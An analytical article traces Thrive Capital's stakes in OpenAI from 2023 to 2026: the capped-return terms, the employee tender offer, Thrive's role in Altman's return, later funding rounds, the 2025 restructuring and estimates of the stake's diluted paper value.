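Thrive's 0.45% stake in OpenAI did not entitle it to 0.45% of the profits, because returns were capped and, according to Fortune's documents, investors would get their money back in a set order, starting with a group called "first close partners". Mathews and Kahn could not tell whether this meant OpenAI's early backers, such as Khosla Ventures and Reid Hoffman's foundation, or a later group.

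Microsoft would then receive 75% of profits. According to the documents, its investment would total $13 billion once the new deal closed, so OpenAI would have to earn about $17.3 billion in profit to repay it in full. But for 2022, OpenAI projected costs of about $544.5 million and a loss of more than $508 million, which implies revenue of about $36 million. Mathews and Kahn pointed out that venture investors might make money sooner by reselling their shares than by waiting for OpenAI to pay out profits.

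The documents also gave maximum payouts. Microsoft could make up to $92 billion, about seven times its $13 billion investment. Fortune reported that the venture firms in the tender offer could make up to $150 billion, but that would be 500 times the $300 million they spent, and OpenAI had capped its first investors' returns at 100 times. The $150 billion limit more likely covered a wider group. The Decoder's *Microsoft to invest ten billion US dollars in OpenAI* (2023) applies it to "the other venture capitalists", which could include firms that had invested earlier.

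None of these reports gives Thrive's cap. Semafor wrote that the cap varied between groups of investors, and the forum post *Info on OpenAI’s “profit cap”* reports that in 2021 Altman described the cap as "single digits now", apparently meaning the multiple available to new investors. If Thrive had the same limit as Microsoft, about seven times the investment, its $130 million could have returned at most about $920 million. But Thrive was buying units from employees, and a buyer would normally take over the seller's rights, so the cap may have depended on when each employee had received the units.

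As a buyer of employees' shares, Thrive also ranked low in the order of payment if OpenAI failed, and there is no sign that it had a formal say in how the company was run. Stern mentions that GitHub let Thrive observe its board meetings but describes no such right at OpenAI. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, Kushner learned of it afterwards. Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, called him within an hour of hearing the news. Thrive then tried to influence the directors from outside, as one would expect of an investor with no vote on the board.

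### The $86 billion tender offer and Altman's dismissal

By then Thrive had agreed to buy many more shares. According to Stern, it committed in August 2023 to buying $400 million of a $500 million tender offer for employees' shares. Shontell dates the agreement to October and gives the valuation as $86 billion, almost three times that of the first purchase. At that valuation, $400 million buys about 0.47% of OpenAI, roughly the same percentage Thrive got in its first purchase for a third of the money.

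The tender offer was still open when the board dismissed Altman on 17 November. If OpenAI's staff had left with him, the shares Thrive already owned could have lost most of their value. Stern writes that Thrive had $700 million of its own money at stake, but that probably overstates what it could have lost, because the tender offer was not completed until February 2024 and Thrive had probably not yet paid the $400 million. Without that $400 million, Stern's total falls to about $300 million, and the documented first purchase was only $130 million.

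The unfinished tender offer also gave Thrive some leverage. OpenAI had about 750 employees, so a $500 million sale would have averaged about $670,000 each, though long-serving staff would have received much more than recent recruits. The crisis put that money at risk, so employees who had waited years to sell had a strong financial reason to want the crisis resolved.

Thrive had its own reason to want Altman back at OpenAI. Microsoft reportedly favoured his starting a new AI laboratory inside Microsoft, which would not have benefited OpenAI's other shareholders. Stern writes that Thrive reportedly pressured the directors through contacts at Microsoft, approached other investors, shaped press coverage and prepared lawsuits. But Stern says he relied mainly on public reports, and that Kushner refused to discuss the details with him and others were reluctant to.

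Lightcap gave Shontell a gentler account, in which Kushner asked how Lightcap was and how he could help, and didn't bring up Thrive's investment. They spoke around the clock for the next five days. The Financial Times profile, citing several people who knew about the events, says Kushner was instrumental in Altman's return and advised senior staff as they rallied employees behind him. Altman was back by 22 November, and the tender offer went ahead. Thrive clearly helped Altman, but the threat of mass resignations would have put heavy pressure on the board even if no investor had been involved.

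### Purchases from 2024 to 2026

In October 2024, OpenAI raised almost $7 billion at a valuation of $150 billion. Thrive led the round and contributed more than $1 billion, according to the Financial Times profile, while Royle puts the investment at $1.3 billion. More than half of Thrive's contribution came from its own funds and the rest from its partners. The money went to OpenAI, and Thrive received preferred shares, which gave it priority in payment. Sequoia and Andreessen Horowitz, which had bought alongside Thrive in early 2023, did not take part in this round.

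OpenAI also gave Thrive the option to invest another $1 billion later at a price agreed in advance. Stern says the price was based on the same $150 billion valuation and the option ran through January 2026. According to the Financial Times, the option ran only until the end of 2025. At the $500 billion valuation OpenAI reached in 2025, shares bought for $1 billion under the option would be worth about $3.3 billion, before any dilution.

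It is unclear whether Thrive used the option on those terms. The Next Web reports that after the 2023 deals Thrive committed around $1 billion more, in rounds that valued OpenAI at $150 billion and then $285 billion. That total looks too low, since Thrive put in more than that in October 2024 alone. The $285 billion valuation is also odd. If Thrive bought at that valuation late in 2025, it paid far less than the price at the time, as an option would allow, but nearly twice the price Stern gives. Thrive and OpenAI may have changed the option's terms, or Thrive may have made a separate purchase earlier in the year.

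Thrive was due to invest again in early 2026. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Set to Raise $10 Billion From MGX, Coatue, Thrive* (2026) lists it among the participants in the venture investors' part of a round worth more than $120 billion. Five other investors were to lead that part, including Andreessen Horowitz and MGX, an investment fund backed by Abu Dhabi's government.

| Deal | Valuation | Thrive's reported amount | What it bought |
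|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2023 | $27–29 billion | About $130 million | Probably all or mostly existing shares |
| Agreed in 2023, completed in February 2024 | $86 billion | $400 million pledged | Employees' shares |
| October 2024 | $150 billion | $1 billion to $1.3 billion, including partners' money | New preferred shares |
| Date unclear, after October 2024 | $285 billion | Unclear | Unclear |
| March 2026 (planned) | About $850 billion | Unknown | New shares |

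### The end of the capped returns

According to OpenAI, its restructuring in October 2025 gave all holders the same ordinary stock, which changed the terms of everything Thrive had bought before then. Ordinary stock has no limit on its return, so Thrive could now gain from any further rise in OpenAI's value. Thrive would also have lost the payment priority it obtained in 2024, but the shares it bought from employees would no longer rank below other investors' shares.

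The end of the cap could have added billions of dollars to the value of Thrive's first stake. If the limit was seven times Thrive's money, the stake would have reached it at a valuation of about $200 billion, ignoring dilution. Even if the limit rose by the reported 20% in both 2025 and 2026, the maximum payout would have been only about $1.3 billion. Kushner had been confident that OpenAI could solve its structural problems, and he turned out to be right about capped returns.

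Thrive's gain depends on how many ordinary shares it received for its old units. OpenAI could reasonably have given fewer shares to holders with low caps, since their units entitled them to less. Neither Stern nor The Next Web gives the number Thrive received.

### The 2026 letter and the partial sale

In August 2026 Thrive sent its investors its first formal letter. The Next Web, citing Bloomberg, says one of the firm's funds had grown to about $3.7 billion, mostly because of OpenAI and SpaceX. A Chinese summary of the letter, 中财网's *库什纳警示硅谷AI投资过热 Thrive坚持集中押注策略* (2026), identifies the fund as an early one from 2022 that started with $516 million, so its value had risen about sevenfold.

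The letter also disclosed that Thrive was selling part of its OpenAI stake. The Next Web gives no size, price or buyer for the sale, and does not say whether the shares came from the first purchase or a later one. Thrive may therefore have sold all, some or none of the shares it bought in 2023.

The sale partly addresses a complaint that an institutional investor made to the Financial Times in 2024, that Thrive was building up "very expensive inventory without selling any of their old inventory." When venture funds sell holdings, they pay their investors, and until then a gain exists only on paper. According to 中财网, Thrive had returned more than $1 billion to its investors in the previous 12 months and expected to return more over the next few quarters. It is unclear how much of that came from OpenAI, and The Next Web writes that the fund had so far turned almost none of its gains into cash.

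Kushner may also have thought that OpenAI shares had become expensive. The letter warned against Silicon Valley's enthusiasm for AI and said that even an excellent company is not a good investment at every price. But a fund with so much of its value in two companies would have reason to sell some shares even if it expected them to keep rising. Days later, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Joshua Kushner's Thrive Capital Discloses $215 Million Amazon Stake* that Thrive had bought shares in Amazon, a much older, publicly traded technology company.

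### The paper value of the first stake

OpenAI's most recent valuation is $1.25 trillion, about 43 times the $29 billion valuation of early 2023. Reuters' *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* (2026) reported the first $11 billion of the round on 7 November. Within a week the total reached $15 billion, according to a CNBC report relayed in 24/7 Wall St.'s *OpenAI Raises $15 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026). Multiplying $130 million by 43 gives a paper value of about $5.6 billion.

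This calculation assumes that Thrive still owns 0.45% of the company, but Thrive's percentage fell each time OpenAI issued new shares to others. If a company worth $90 million raises $10 million, the new investors own 10% of it, and an earlier investor who owned 1% now owns 0.9%. The company is now worth $100 million, but the earlier investor's shares are still worth $900,000.

The largest known dilution came in early 2026. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Funding on Track to Top $100 Billion in Latest Round* (2026) put OpenAI's value before the new money at $730 billion. Adding $120 billion brought it to $850 billion, so the percentage held by earlier shareholders who bought nothing in the round shrank by about 14%. It shrank by between 4% and 5% in the October 2024 round and by just over 1% in the November 2026 round. Together, the three rounds would have reduced a 0.45% stake to about 0.36%, worth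 $4.5 billion at the latest valuation.

Even $4.5 billion is probably too high. It doesn't account for the shares OpenAI issued in 2025, those it gave to employees, any loss to Thrive when its capped units became ordinary stock, or the partial sale of 2026.

If the first stake had grown in proportion to OpenAI's valuation, it would have been worth $3.8 billion at the $850 billion valuation of early 2026. The entire fund described in Thrive's letter was worth $3.7 billion, including its SpaceX holding, so the stake must have been worth less than $3.8 billion if that fund made the whole purchase. But $130 million would have been a quarter of the fund's original $516 million, so Thrive may have split the purchase between funds.

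The $1.25 trillion valuation depends on a small number of buyers. OpenAI had raised $15 billion by 12 November, which was 1.2% of that valuation. It had first asked for a higher price, which *OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back* (Dina, 2026) gives as $1.4 trillion and Reuters gives as $1.5 trillion. Some investors had reduced their commitments as AI stocks fell. Neither article names Thrive among the buyers.
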